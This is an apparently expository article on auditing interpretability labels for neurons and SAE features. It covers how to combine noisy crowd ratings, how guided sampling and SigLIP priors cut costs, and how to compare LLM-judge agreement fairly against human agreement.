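Suppose two of three raters say yes and η is 0.23. If the concept is present, the probability of these answers is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.136, and if it is absent, 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.041. (Both would be multiplied by 3 for the possible orders, which makes no difference.) With a 1% prior, the probability that the concept is present is

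0.01 × 0.136 / (0.01 × 0.136 + 0.99 × 0.041) = 0.033

and with a 50% prior it is 0.77.

| Prior | Two of three say yes | All three say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 27% |
| 5% | 15% | 66% |
| 50% | 77% | 97% |

A majority vote would record the concept as present in all six cases. With a 1% prior, four raters must all mark the concept as present before it is more likely to be present than absent. At the first version's error rate of 13%, two votes out of three would give a 6% probability that the concept is present with a 1% prior, and 87% with a 50% prior.

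*Beyond Top Activations* tries two kinds of prior. The uniform prior is 5% for every image, and results barely change for values between 2% and 20%. The other prior starts from SigLIP's estimate for each image.

The formula assumes that raters err independently and at the same rate on every image and concept, which is probably not true. If it were, Fleiss' kappa could be at most (1 − 2 × 0.23)² = 0.29, but the workers in the ten-neuron test reached 0.395. Mistakes probably cluster on certain images or concepts, so a third or fourth rater often repeats the error of the first two. The team acknowledges that some of these "mistakes" may also be errors or ambiguities in ImageNet's labels. It tried a formula with a separate error rate for each image, but this did slightly worse, possibly because even nine ratings are too few to estimate such a rate.

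Using better raters can reduce errors more than adding raters. Three of the study's authors rated 150 images for each of the same ten neurons and reached a kappa of 0.774. If their errors were independent, their error rate would be at most about 6%, compared with 13% for a majority vote of three crowd workers. Colleagues who have discussed the task may share some errors, so 6% is optimistic. Still, a small audit would probably do better with one or two careful raters than with a crowd.

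The best number of raters per image depends on the budget. With a small budget, money is better spent on new images, because each adds information about the correlation, while another rating only corrects mistakes on an image already labelled. With a larger budget, it makes sense to add raters. At about $2.20 per label, the team settled on 180 images with three raters each, and expected its estimated correlations to be off by about 20% with the SigLIP prior or 25% with the uniform one. The first version had used 90 images with two raters each and expected errors of only 12% and 16%, respectively. It assumed a lower rater error rate, which probably explains much of the difference.

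Errors of this size partly cancel out when a study averages over 100 neurons to compare labelling methods. They are more serious when an auditor is deciding whether to accept or reject one particular label, and that decision would need more images or better raters.

### What it cost, and which methods won

The published study covered 100 random neurons in each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five methods labeled each neuron, giving 1,000 neuron-label pairs.

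| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from guided sampling | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Saving from combining ratings | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Cost without either | $108,000 | $90,000 |
| Actual cost | $720 | $2,160 |

The total saving is therefore about 40-fold, compared with 150-fold in the first version and 60-fold in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a workshop poster by the same team. The factor evidently depends on the test conditions, but even a 40-fold saving makes an otherwise unaffordable study cheap.

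The next table gives the average correlation for each method under both priors, from *Beyond Top Activations*.

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
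| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranked first in every column. The team thinks this is because it is the only one of the five methods that fits a neuron's entire activation range. DnD and MAIA, which use language models to write their labels, did no better than the simpler methods. The team suggests that they focus on strong activations and produce labels that are too specific. The quality of their labels also varied more, and MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which can't be checked against an image.

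All the averages are low, partly because of rater errors and partly because many neurons in these networks respond to several unrelated things, such as trains and invertebrates. A few neurons were much clearer, including one in ViT-B-16 that seems to activate only on mountain goats and scored above 0.5. The team did not test SAE features, which tend to respond to fewer things, but expects language-model methods to do better on them.

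### How much of the verdict comes from SigLIP?

Using SigLIP to guide sampling mostly affects the precision of the estimate, because the weights correct for its choices. Its mistakes can still harm the estimate when the sample is only 180 images. Suppose SigLIP misses a concept in one image in 1,000, and the neuron is also inactive on those images. They can then enter the sample almost only through the 36 uniform draws, which have about a 4% chance of including even one of them.

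Using SigLIP as a prior can change the answer, because the score then combines its prediction with the raters' votes. If SigLIP gives a concept a 1% chance of appearing in an image that does show it, three correct human votes raise that probability only to 27%.

The choice of prior affects the main finding. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect was statistically significant on both networks with the SigLIP prior (*p* = 0.002 and 0.004), but on neither with the uniform prior (*p* = 0.06 and 0.43). The study's version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to find its labels, and the five methods were selected by an automatic evaluation with SigLIP. A bias in SigLIP could therefore favour Linear Explanations at several stages. Its lead over the other three methods was significant with both priors, so that result doesn't depend on the SigLIP prior.

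*Beyond Top Activations* reports several checks on this dependence:

- Sampling with other models made little difference. The older model CLIP raised the error by about 5% in relative terms, and the newer SigLIP 2 lowered it by about 2%.
- With SigLIP 2 as the prior, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks. However, SigLIP 2 is a close relative and may share SigLIP's mistakes.
- In a test without raters, the team used each method's labels to find neurons that could recognise new classes of images. Linear Explanations did best on all three datasets, though on one it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726.

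The team also measured how well guided sampling works when SigLIP detects the concept poorly. The table gives the average relative error of the estimated correlation for 180 images. Detection accuracy is the probability that SigLIP scores a random image with the concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| SigLIP's detection accuracy | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling |
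|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guided sampling was never worse than uniform sampling, but it brought almost no benefit for the concepts SigLIP couldn't recognise. Human judgement is most valuable for those concepts, and auditors would need almost as many human ratings for them as with uniform sampling.

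SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than SigLIP combined with raters. That works out to an error of roughly 23%, slightly lower than the 25% expected from the same raters with a uniform prior. By the team's figures, matching SigLIP takes about 800 human ratings per label. The combination does best between 100 and 1,000 ratings per label, and human ratings alone do best above about 1,000.

These thresholds come from ten neurons and ImageNet classes that the team chose because they were fairly unambiguous. An auditor of SAE labels can't assume that a language model recognises "polite refusals" as reliably as SigLIP recognises a mountain goat. The auditor could test this on a small set of texts with carefully checked answers. Methods that use a human sample to correct a language model's ratings also need such a set.

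Raters would also take longer with text. If a rater needed ten seconds per excerpt instead of one second per image, the 540 ratings for each label would cost about $22 at the same hourly pay and fees. The $2,160 that paid for 1,000 neuron labels would then cover 100 SAE labels.

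## How can human-LLM agreement be compared fairly with human-human agreement?

An LLM judge looks trustworthy if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is fair only if both figures come from the same items, the same question and the same kind of comparison partner. Even then, when people agree poorly, an LLM can match their level of agreement while missing much of what their judgments have in common, and a small study can fail to detect a large gap. Two other methods put the LLM in a person's place. One recomputes the group's agreement after the substitution, and the other tests whether the LLM is about as close to the remaining raters as the person it replaces. Three audits of feature explanations have used these kinds of comparison. One reports no human-human figure, and another is too small to rule out a large gap. In the third, the LLM passed a test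 that a guessing judge would often pass if the people were guessing too.

### Two figures side by side

A human-LLM agreement figure is hard to interpret without a human-human figure to compare it with. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new way to train SAEs and scores the resulting features by detection, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 15 new texts per feature. To check the judge, three people did the same task for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. On average, their predictions matched the judge's 97.3% of the time, and their accuracy scores correlated with the judge's at 0.74. Jin and colleagues take this as confirmation that GPT-5-mini is a suitable proxy for people.

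The paper doesn't report how often the three people agreed with each other. The match rates for the three people were 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6%. If all three worked on the same items, as the description suggests, any two of them differed on at most 5.7% of answers, so human-human agreement was between 94.3% and nearly 100%. The judge's 97.3% falls inside this range, so it could be better or worse than a person's. The correlations for the three people, 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, are even harder to interpret because they are based on only 30 features. The 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

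The people and the judge also did different tasks. Each person first wrote an explanation from the activating examples and then made predictions from it, while GPT-5-mini used an explanation written by another LLM. The 97.3% is therefore a comparison of two complete procedures, and it doesn't show whether the judge interprets a given explanation as a person would.

The match rate suggests that people and the judge made some of the same mistakes. The judge's average accuracy was about 92% for the two kinds of SAE in the human study. If the 30 features were typical, it got about 35 of the 450 predictions wrong, but each person disagreed with it on only 10 to 15. Because the questions were yes-or-no, a person who avoided one of the judge's errors must have disagreed with it, so each person would have shared at least 20 of those errors. Perhaps the features responded to something that neither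 people nor LLMs could see in the examples.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It studies mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or "experts". It uses SAE features to write explanations of when the router picks an expert, and has GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether new excerpts fit the explanations. Two people independently made the same yes-or-no judgements on 150 excerpts, six for each of 25 experts in the open model gpt-oss-20b.

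| | Human-human | Human-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.807 ± 0.070 | 0.857 ± 0.050 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.487 ± 0.165 | 0.602 ± 0.150 |

Both columns compare pairs of individual raters on the same excerpts. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the LLM is "at least as consistent a judge as a human rater". The strength of that conclusion depends on how demanding a standard a human-human kappa of 0.487 is, and on how precisely 150 excerpts can measure the difference between the columns.

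### Why matching people can be a low bar

Suppose two people's scores both reflect a shared judgement *T*, but each person adds some random noise:

*H*<sub>1</sub> = *T* + *e*<sub>1</sub>, *H*<sub>2</sub> = *T* + *e*<sub>2</sub>

If the two noise terms are independent and equally large, only *T* makes the scores move together. The correlation between the two people is then the share of each person's variance that comes from *T*:

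*R* = σ<sub>T</sub>² / (σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²) = σ<sub>T</sub>² / σ<sub>H</sub>²

Each person's correlation with *T* is σ<sub>T</sub>/σ<sub>H</sub> = √*R*, which is higher than *R* because only one of the two scores is noisy.

Now add an LLM whose scores *L* correlate with *T* at ρ and whose errors have nothing to do with either person's noise. Its covariance with a person comes entirely from *T*, so

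corr(*L*, *H*) = cov(*L*, *T*) / (σ<sub>L</sub>σ<sub>H</sub>) = ρσ<sub>L</sub>σ<sub>T</sub> / (σ<sub>L</sub>σ<sub>H</sub>) = ρ√*R*

The LLM matches human-human agreement when ρ√*R* = *R*, which means ρ = √*R*. Noisier human ratings lower *R*, so the LLM can match human-human agreement with a lower ρ.

| Correlation between two people (*R*) | LLM's correlation with the shared judgement needed to match | Same correlation for the average of three people |
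|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

At *R* = 0.45, an LLM with a ρ of 0.67 agrees with each person as well as people agree with each other, even though it accounts for less than half of the variation in their shared judgement (0.67² = 0.45). Agreement on the coherence ratings in the Atlas study was close to this level, with a single-rater intraclass correlation of 0.43.

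Such an LLM is as good as one person, but when raters are this noisy, auditors usually average several people's ratings, which raises the correlation with *T* to 0.84 for three people. Running the same LLM three times is unlikely to help as much, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes. The LLM may also make systematic mistakes, such as approving every label that is slightly too broad. Rating more labels would not correct the resulting error in its estimate for the library, whereas people's errors, if random, would largely cancel out over a library of 10,000 labels.

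An auditor can also estimate ρ by dividing the human-LLM correlation by √*R*. In *RouterInterp*, kappa can be used as the correlation if the raters said "yes" about equally often. The LLM's estimated ρ is then 0.602/√0.487 = 0.86, compared with 0.70 for a single person. Taken at face value, this means the LLM was closer to the two people's shared judgement than either person was.

The derivation assumes that people's errors are independent. If both people misread the question in the same way, the misreading becomes part of *T*, and an LLM that reads the question correctly gets a lower ρ.

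### "No significant difference" does not show equivalence

Lasy and colleagues also report "no statistically significant difference" between human-human and human-LLM agreement. That would be reassuring only if the study could have detected a difference large enough to matter.

The human-LLM kappa is higher than the human-human kappa by 0.602 − 0.487 = 0.115. If the two estimates were independent, this difference would have a standard deviation of √(0.165² + 0.150²) = 0.22 and a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.55. With spreads this large, even a human-LLM kappa of 0.06 would not have differed significantly from the human-human kappa.

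This is probably too pessimistic. Both estimates use the same excerpts and raters, so some of their random errors should cancel out. The reported spreads are also surprisingly wide. For 150 independent excerpts, raw agreement of 0.807 should have a standard error of about 0.03, less than half the reported 0.070. The paper mentions "repeated resampling" without describing it, so it isn't clear what causes the extra spread.

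To show that two raters are equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the largest difference they would accept, called the margin, and assume that the true difference is larger until the data show otherwise. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. A non-inferiority test checks only that the LLM isn't worse by more than the margin.

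With a margin of 0.1 in kappa, the LLM in *RouterInterp* fails both the non-inferiority and equivalence tests on the reported spreads, because the 90% interval for the difference in kappa is about −0.25 to 0.48. If the true spreads were half as large, the interval would be about −0.07 to 0.30, and the LLM would pass for non-inferiority but not for equivalence. It would fail equivalence because it might agree with people noticeably better than they agree with each other, which is no reason to reject it as a cheaper rater.

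The number of items a study needs depends largely on the margin, meaning the shortfall in human-LLM agreement it aims to rule out. Suppose human-human and human-LLM agreement are truly equal, but on a quarter of the items one pair agrees and the other doesn't. A study then needs about 155 items for an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 10 percentage points in raw agreement, and about 620 for a shortfall of 5 points.

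### Replacing one rater with the LLM

Researchers can replace one of the human raters with the LLM and measure how the group's agreement changes. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) did this in *ACORN* with 3,500 short explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five people had rated each explanation on eight criteria, such as whether it was factual or contained unnecessary information. They replaced a randomly chosen rater with an LLM, recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, and averaged the result over 20 repetitions.

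If alpha falls, the LLM's ratings differ from people's more than another person's would. If it stays the same, the LLM agrees with people about as much as another person would. If it rises, the LLM's ratings match the majority more often than a typical person's do, which helps identify the common view but hides minority opinions. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B kept alpha the same or raised it on most criteria. Gemma-2 27B, the smallest of the four, lowered it on all but three criteria.

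Replacing one human rater with the LLM makes the gap between human-LLM and human-human agreement look smaller than it is, because the average still includes pairs of humans. Suppose people agree with each other at 0.60 and with the LLM at 0.45. With five raters, the replacement changes only four of the ten pairs, so the average falls to (6 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.45)/10 = 0.54. With three raters, it changes two of the three pairs, and the average falls to 0.50. A drop in alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports the number of raters.

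Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, turned the replacement method into a non-inferiority test. Their procedure draws a random sample of items with replacement, picks three human ratings for each item, and calculates alpha. It then swaps one of the three ratings for the LLM's and calculates alpha again. After many repetitions, the LLM passes if the loss of agreement stays within the margin in at least about 95% of them. With three raters, the default margin is

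ε = 0.1 × (1 − *R*<sub>h</sub>)

where *R*<sub>h</sub> is the people's own alpha. If people reach 0.90, the LLM may lower alpha by 0.01, and if they reach 0.50, by 0.05. Because only two of the three pairs change, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to human-LLM agreement of roughly 0.425 instead of 0.50. The test never needs to know who gave which rating, so it suits crowdsourced audits in which each person rates only a few items.

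Omar and colleagues tried the test on simulated raters whose accuracy they controlled. LLMs that were less accurate than the people passed less than 5% of the time. More accurate LLMs passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. They also tried the test on one set of real images with known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

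The generous margin for noisy raters makes the test too easy to pass when people barely agree. In the simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

### Comparing the LLM with a majority

Many papers compare the LLM with the majority vote of several people but compare people with each other one to one. This favours the LLM, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's answer. Suppose three people and an LLM all answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two people would agree 68% of the time on average, but the LLM would agree with the majority vote about 74% of the time, despite being no more accurate than each person.

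| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 68% |
| The LLM with one person | 68% |
| The LLM with the majority of the three people | 74% |
| One person with a majority that includes their own vote | 84% |

Suppose an LLM is exactly as good as each of three human raters at answering yes-or-no questions. It can agree with their majority vote 74% of the time while two people agree with each other only 68% of the time, so a paper that compares these figures makes the LLM look better than a person. The LLM looks worse if the paper instead compares its 74% with how often each person agrees with a majority that includes their own vote, which is 84%. Ratings on a scale have the same problem. When two people's ratings correlate at 0.45, an LLM no better than either of them correlates at about 0.57 with the average of three people's ratings.

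In the *ACORN* study, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority vote of five human raters. Brassard and colleagues count this against using GPT-4o as a complete replacement for human raters. But a single human rater wouldn't correlate perfectly with the majority vote either, and we can't tell whether 0.72 is good or bad without knowing a single rater's correlation.

The researchers also tried the LLM as an extra rater. The majority vote of two people plus an LLM correlated with the original five-person majority at 0.83, while the majority vote of three people reached 0.89. They conclude that adding another person helps more than adding an LLM. This may well be true, but the comparison favors the third person, whose vote was already counted in the five-person majority. A fairer test would compare both groups with the two people who were in neither.

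### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve the problem of the majority by leaving people out one at a time. The LLM and the person left out both face the same opponents, namely everyone else. The test needs at least three people, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same answer as the LLM, and what share gave the same answer as the person left out. (For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' scores instead.)
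2. Count how often the LLM's score is at least as high as the person's. This proportion, *A*<sub>LLM</sub>, is the LLM's advantage probability. Count the reverse as well to get *A*<sub>person</sub>. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether *A*<sub>LLM</sub> > *A*<sub>person</sub> − ε with a one-sided paired *t*-test. The tolerance ε allows for the fact that an LLM is cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for each person, then correct the *p*-values for multiple testing with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which allows for the overlap between the tests.
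5. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of people for whom the LLM passes step 3 after the correction. If ω is at least 0.5, the LLM may replace human raters.

Calderon and colleagues set ε, the leeway given to the LLM, at 0.2 when it is compared with experts, 0.15 with skilled raters and 0.1 with crowd workers. The LLM gets the most leeway against experts because experts cost the most, even though an auditor may have hired them because accuracy matters.

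The choice can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the person left out is closer to the others on 14, the LLM is closer on 10, and they tie on 76. *A*<sub>person</sub> is then 0.90 and *A*<sub>LLM</sub> is 0.86. The difference for each item is 1, −1 or 0, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so

*t* = (0.04 − ε) / (0.49/√100)

With ε = 0.15, *t* is −2.24 and *p* is about 0.014, so the LLM wins. With ε = 0.1, *p* is about 0.11 and it loses. If the figures for the other people were similar, the LLM would win against all of them at ε = 0.15 even though each person was closer to the others than the LLM was, because a win means only that the LLM isn't much worse.

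*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) used the test to justify an LLM judge for feature descriptions. The model writes one set of texts with the described feature amplified and two more sets, each with a random feature amplified. The judge reads the description and picks the set that fits it. Three graduate students did the same for 100 features, half from Llama-3.1 8B and half from Gemma-2 2B. With ε = 0.15, the judge's winning rate was 1 and *p* was 0.03. The test produces a *p*-value for each student, and the paper doesn't say which one this is.

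The paper also doesn't report how often the students agreed with each other, which matters because a judge can pass this test even if everyone guesses. Suppose the three students and the judge had each picked one of the three sets at random for every feature. On each feature, the judge would be closer to the other two students than the left-out student was with probability 2/9, and further away with the same probability. The expected difference is 0 and its standard error over 100 features is √(4/9)/√100 = 0.067, so a tolerance of 0.15 is more than two standard errors. By a rough calculation, the guessing judge would pass, with a winning rate of at least 0.5, in more than half of such studies, and would reach a winning rate of 1 in over a third. Its average advantage probability, which Calderon and colleagues recommend for comparing judges, would be 0.78. They note that disagreement among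 people makes a pass less likely, but with this tolerance a pass can still be more likely than not.

The judge was almost certainly not guessing, since in the main experiments it picked the right set for 56.5% of one group of Gemma-2 2B features with the same type of description, compared with 33% by chance. But the test result doesn't show how well the students did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later write that the judge "outperformed human annotators" and use this to explain why human ratings in a separate study fit their automatic results less well than expected. A winning rate of 1 doesn't support that claim, because with ε = 0.15 the judge could reach it even if each student was slightly closer to the others than the judge was.

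The researchers could settle the question without measuring agreement. They know which set of texts came from the feature, so they could count how often each student and the judge picked it.

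## When can an LLM judge replace human raters, and when does it mislead?

An LLM judge can replace a human rater when the written instructions and the evidence contain everything needed to answer, and a sample of human ratings has confirmed this for the question at hand. In a replication of 14 political science studies, recent LLMs agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In other studies, LLMs agreed with one another more than with people, or misjudged one of the compared methods far more than the rest. Biased LLM ratings can still be useful, because a random sample of human ratings can correct their average. But the correction makes the estimate much more precise only if the LLM and people agree closely on individual items.

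### The best case for replacement

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published studies. From each they took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts at random. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 LLMs answered independently from a written codebook. The researchers did no training and never discussed hard cases, so they had no information about the task that the LLMs lacked.

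The table gives average Krippendorff's alphas. It leaves out the oldest LLM, Mistral 7B, which did worse.

| Studies | Human-human agreement | Human-LLM agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with human alpha above 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with human alpha below 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The LLMs also had trouble with the same texts as the human coders. In the more reliable studies, they matched the third coder's answer 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed. Disagreement among the LLMs, measured on a scale from 0 to 0.5, was 0.075 on texts where all three coders agreed and 0.250 where the coders were split. The team also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the LLMs did.

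Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and vague rules cause much of the disagreement, and that a human answer shouldn't automatically take precedence when an LLM gives a different one. They see little reason to prefer attentive human coders over LLMs on quality alone.

The parallel fall in the two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because noisier human answers lower both figures even if the LLM is mediocre. If we treat alpha roughly as a correlation and divide by the square root of human-human agreement, as in the previous section, the LLMs' correlation with the people's shared judgement is 0.60 to 0.82 in the reliable studies and 0.55 to 0.83 in the others. These levels are better evidence, because we can compare them with a single coder's own correlation with the shared judgement, which would be about 0.78 in the reliable studies and 0.53 in the others.

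Not every split text was ambiguous. When three coders split on a yes-or-no question, two of them always form a majority, and the LLMs agreed with that majority 66% of the time. If the texts had supported both answers equally well, agreement would have been about 50%, so some of the splits were probably mistakes by one coder.

The human agreement used as the benchmark was also low, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. When they wrote a clearer codebook for one study, human-human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several LLMs then reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human raters, but two small LLMs got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 LLMs, had helped draft the standard codebooks, which might have made them easier for LLMs to apply. However, the main findings held in three studies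 for which the team had the original codebooks.

### Long texts and inferred meanings

LLMs did much worse on descriptions of rituals. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on 567 excerpts about 73 cultures. Two people had marked whether each excerpt described six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing or marching together. Kappa averaged 0.57 between the two people and 0.23 between LLMs.

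Part of this gap comes from weak models. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, marked a behaviour as present in nearly every excerpt, which puts its kappa with any other rater near 0. Six of the 21 pairs among the seven models include Llama. If those six averaged 0, the other 15 averaged about 0.32. If the pairs with the other very small model, Qwen 3 4B, were also at 0, the remaining ten averaged about 0.48, which is slightly below the human figure.

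Goodall and colleagues report that the best LLM matched human reliability on synchronised dancing, because its F1-score and the human kappa were both 0.79. But kappa corrects for chance agreement and F1 doesn't, so the equal numbers don't show equal performance.

In a larger test of 115 other features of the rituals, no LLM averaged an F1 above 0.41. A single expert had coded nearly all of these features, so some of the apparent errors may be the expert's. LLMs did best on features that ethnographers state outright, such as dancing or the purpose of a funeral, and worst on those a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. They also did worse on longer excerpts and on questions with several possible answers.

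For a feature audit, this suggests testing the judge separately on short and long excerpts, and on concrete and abstract concepts. A judge that reliably recognises "names of capital cities" may be much less reliable on "sarcasm".

### A bad prompt can look like a bad judge

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge solutions to maths problems by 12 models in 11 languages. The judge decided whether each final answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the cause was that the model had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers answered both questions for a sample of 179 solutions. Their agreement with the judge was almost perfect on correctness (kappa = 0.932) but close to chance on the cause (kappa = 0.093).

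This could mean that the cause is too vague for anyone to identify, or that LLMs can't identify it. To test this, Beesetty had a second native speaker for each language rate the solutions again. On the 121 solutions where both people gave a clear answer, their kappa was 0.659, so people could apply the category fairly consistently.

Beesetty then gave the same LLM the people's instructions word for word. These instructions had a narrower definition, a worked example and a plain yes-or-no question that also allowed "unclear" as an answer. On the 106 solutions that everyone answered clearly, the LLM's kappa with the second group of people rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The LLM's answers under the two prompts had a kappa of only 0.197 with each other, so most of the gap between the LLM and the people came from the prompt.

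The worked example may have steered both the people and the LLM towards the same narrow reading. The result shows that they can apply this definition in the same way, but not that the definition captures why the solutions failed. The LLM also answered "unclear" on 15 of the 121 solutions, which may have been the harder ones.

The original judge also tended to attribute errors in the data to the model. Two of the problems had lost a necessary clause in their Bengali and Chinese translations, so the reference answer no longer followed from the question. The judge marked 27 of 32 solutions to these problems as dropping a detail, while two groups of people with the same reference answers marked 4 and 8. A feature audit could go wrong in the same way if a bug in the pipeline marked the wrong tokens as activating.

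### Agreement depends on the question

An LLM judge can do well on one question and poorly on another about the same material. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that together perform a task. They used 84 small models built from known programs, so they knew each part's correct role. An LLM agent examined each part, hypothesized its role, planned an experiment to test the hypothesis, and then described both the part and the overall task.

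Two graduate students and two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the results. The main comparison is between the lower of the two human scores and the lower of the two LLM scores, while the human-human figures compare the two students directly. For a smaller set of outputs, Khan and colleagues also compare each student with each judge. The last column averages those four figures and is the fairer comparison because, like the human-human figures, it compares individual raters. All values are kappas, weighted for the questions with three-point scales.

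| Question | Two people | Lower human score with lower LLM score | Two people, smaller set | One person with one LLM, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the description match the part's known role? | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Does the description match the known task? | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Would the planned experiment test the hypothesis? | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The LLMs matched human-human agreement only on the experiments, where people agreed poorly with each other. Khan and colleagues treat the experiment score as too unreliable for their benchmark. On the descriptions, the LLMs fell short of human-human agreement, but their scores are more useful there because a kappa above 0.7 with a person leaves much less room for error than the 0.44 on the experiments. An auditor who checked only whether the LLMs matched human-human agreement would wrongly choose to automate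 the experiment ratings.

For both kinds of description, the raters had a correct answer to compare with, but SAE features don't come with one. To decide whether a label fits a set of excerpts, an LLM judge has to work out what the excerpts have in common. The fact that LLMs can tell whether two descriptions match therefore doesn't imply a kappa of 0.75 on this task.

### Errors that LLMs share

Pipelines often use several LLM judges and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLMs rated each answer. The first three columns of numbers are average correlations between pairs of raters.

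| Question | Two people | Two LLMs | One person and one LLM | People's and LLMs' shared judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Does the answer contain invented content? | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Does it meet the task's checkable requirements? | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

On the first two questions, the LLMs agreed with each other as much as people did, but much less with people. The last column is calculated from the other three and estimates how closely the LLMs' common view matches the people's common view once each rater's individual noise is removed. If *R* is the correlation between two people, *C* between two LLMs and *r* between a person and an LLM, then

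correlation between the shared judgements = *r* / √(*RC*)

For acceptable language, the correlation between the LLMs' common view and the people's common view is 0.207 / √(0.357 × 0.356) = 0.58. Its square is 0.34, so the LLMs' common view accounts for about a third of the variation in the people's.

Averaging the scores of more LLMs removes their individual noise but leaves the errors they share. The average of *k* LLMs correlates with one person at

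*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*C*)

which approaches *r*/√*C* as *k* grows. For acceptable language, the limit is 0.35, about the same as the 0.36 between two people. The average of a large group of people would correlate with another person at about √*R* = 0.60. An unlimited number of these LLMs would therefore be worth roughly one person.

Mukherjee and colleagues go further and conclude that no number of such LLMs would match one person on either of the first two questions. They assume that the gain from each added LLM is a constant fraction of the gain before it, but under the formula above the gains shrink more slowly. By this formula, about eight LLMs would match one person at spotting invented content. For acceptable language, the limit approached by adding more LLMs is too close to the human figure to tell whether they would match one person. The LLMs' shared errors remain a serious problem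 because auditors usually want the judgement of a good panel, not of one person.

Only one of the three questions was checkable, so any difference between checkable questions and other kinds rests on that one example. Most of the five LLMs are well behind the best current models. On a second dataset, of health advice, the team trained three open models on human ratings. The training made them use more of the scale, as people do, but hardly brought their scores closer to the human ones.

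LLM judges can share errors because they learned from similar texts, the explanation Mukherjee and colleagues favour, but also because they were given the same prompt. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the original instructions, and its agreement with Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.33, while its agreement with the human raters was 0.09 or less. Using judges from different developers wouldn't have revealed that the prompt was faulty.

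Disagreement among LLMs is still a useful warning. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which LLMs disagree, since these are often unclear. But reviewers who see only disputed labels will miss the ones that every LLM wrongly accepts. If all the LLMs consider "formal business correspondence" a good label for rejection letters, no person will review it. The human sample should therefore include some labels on which all the judges agree.

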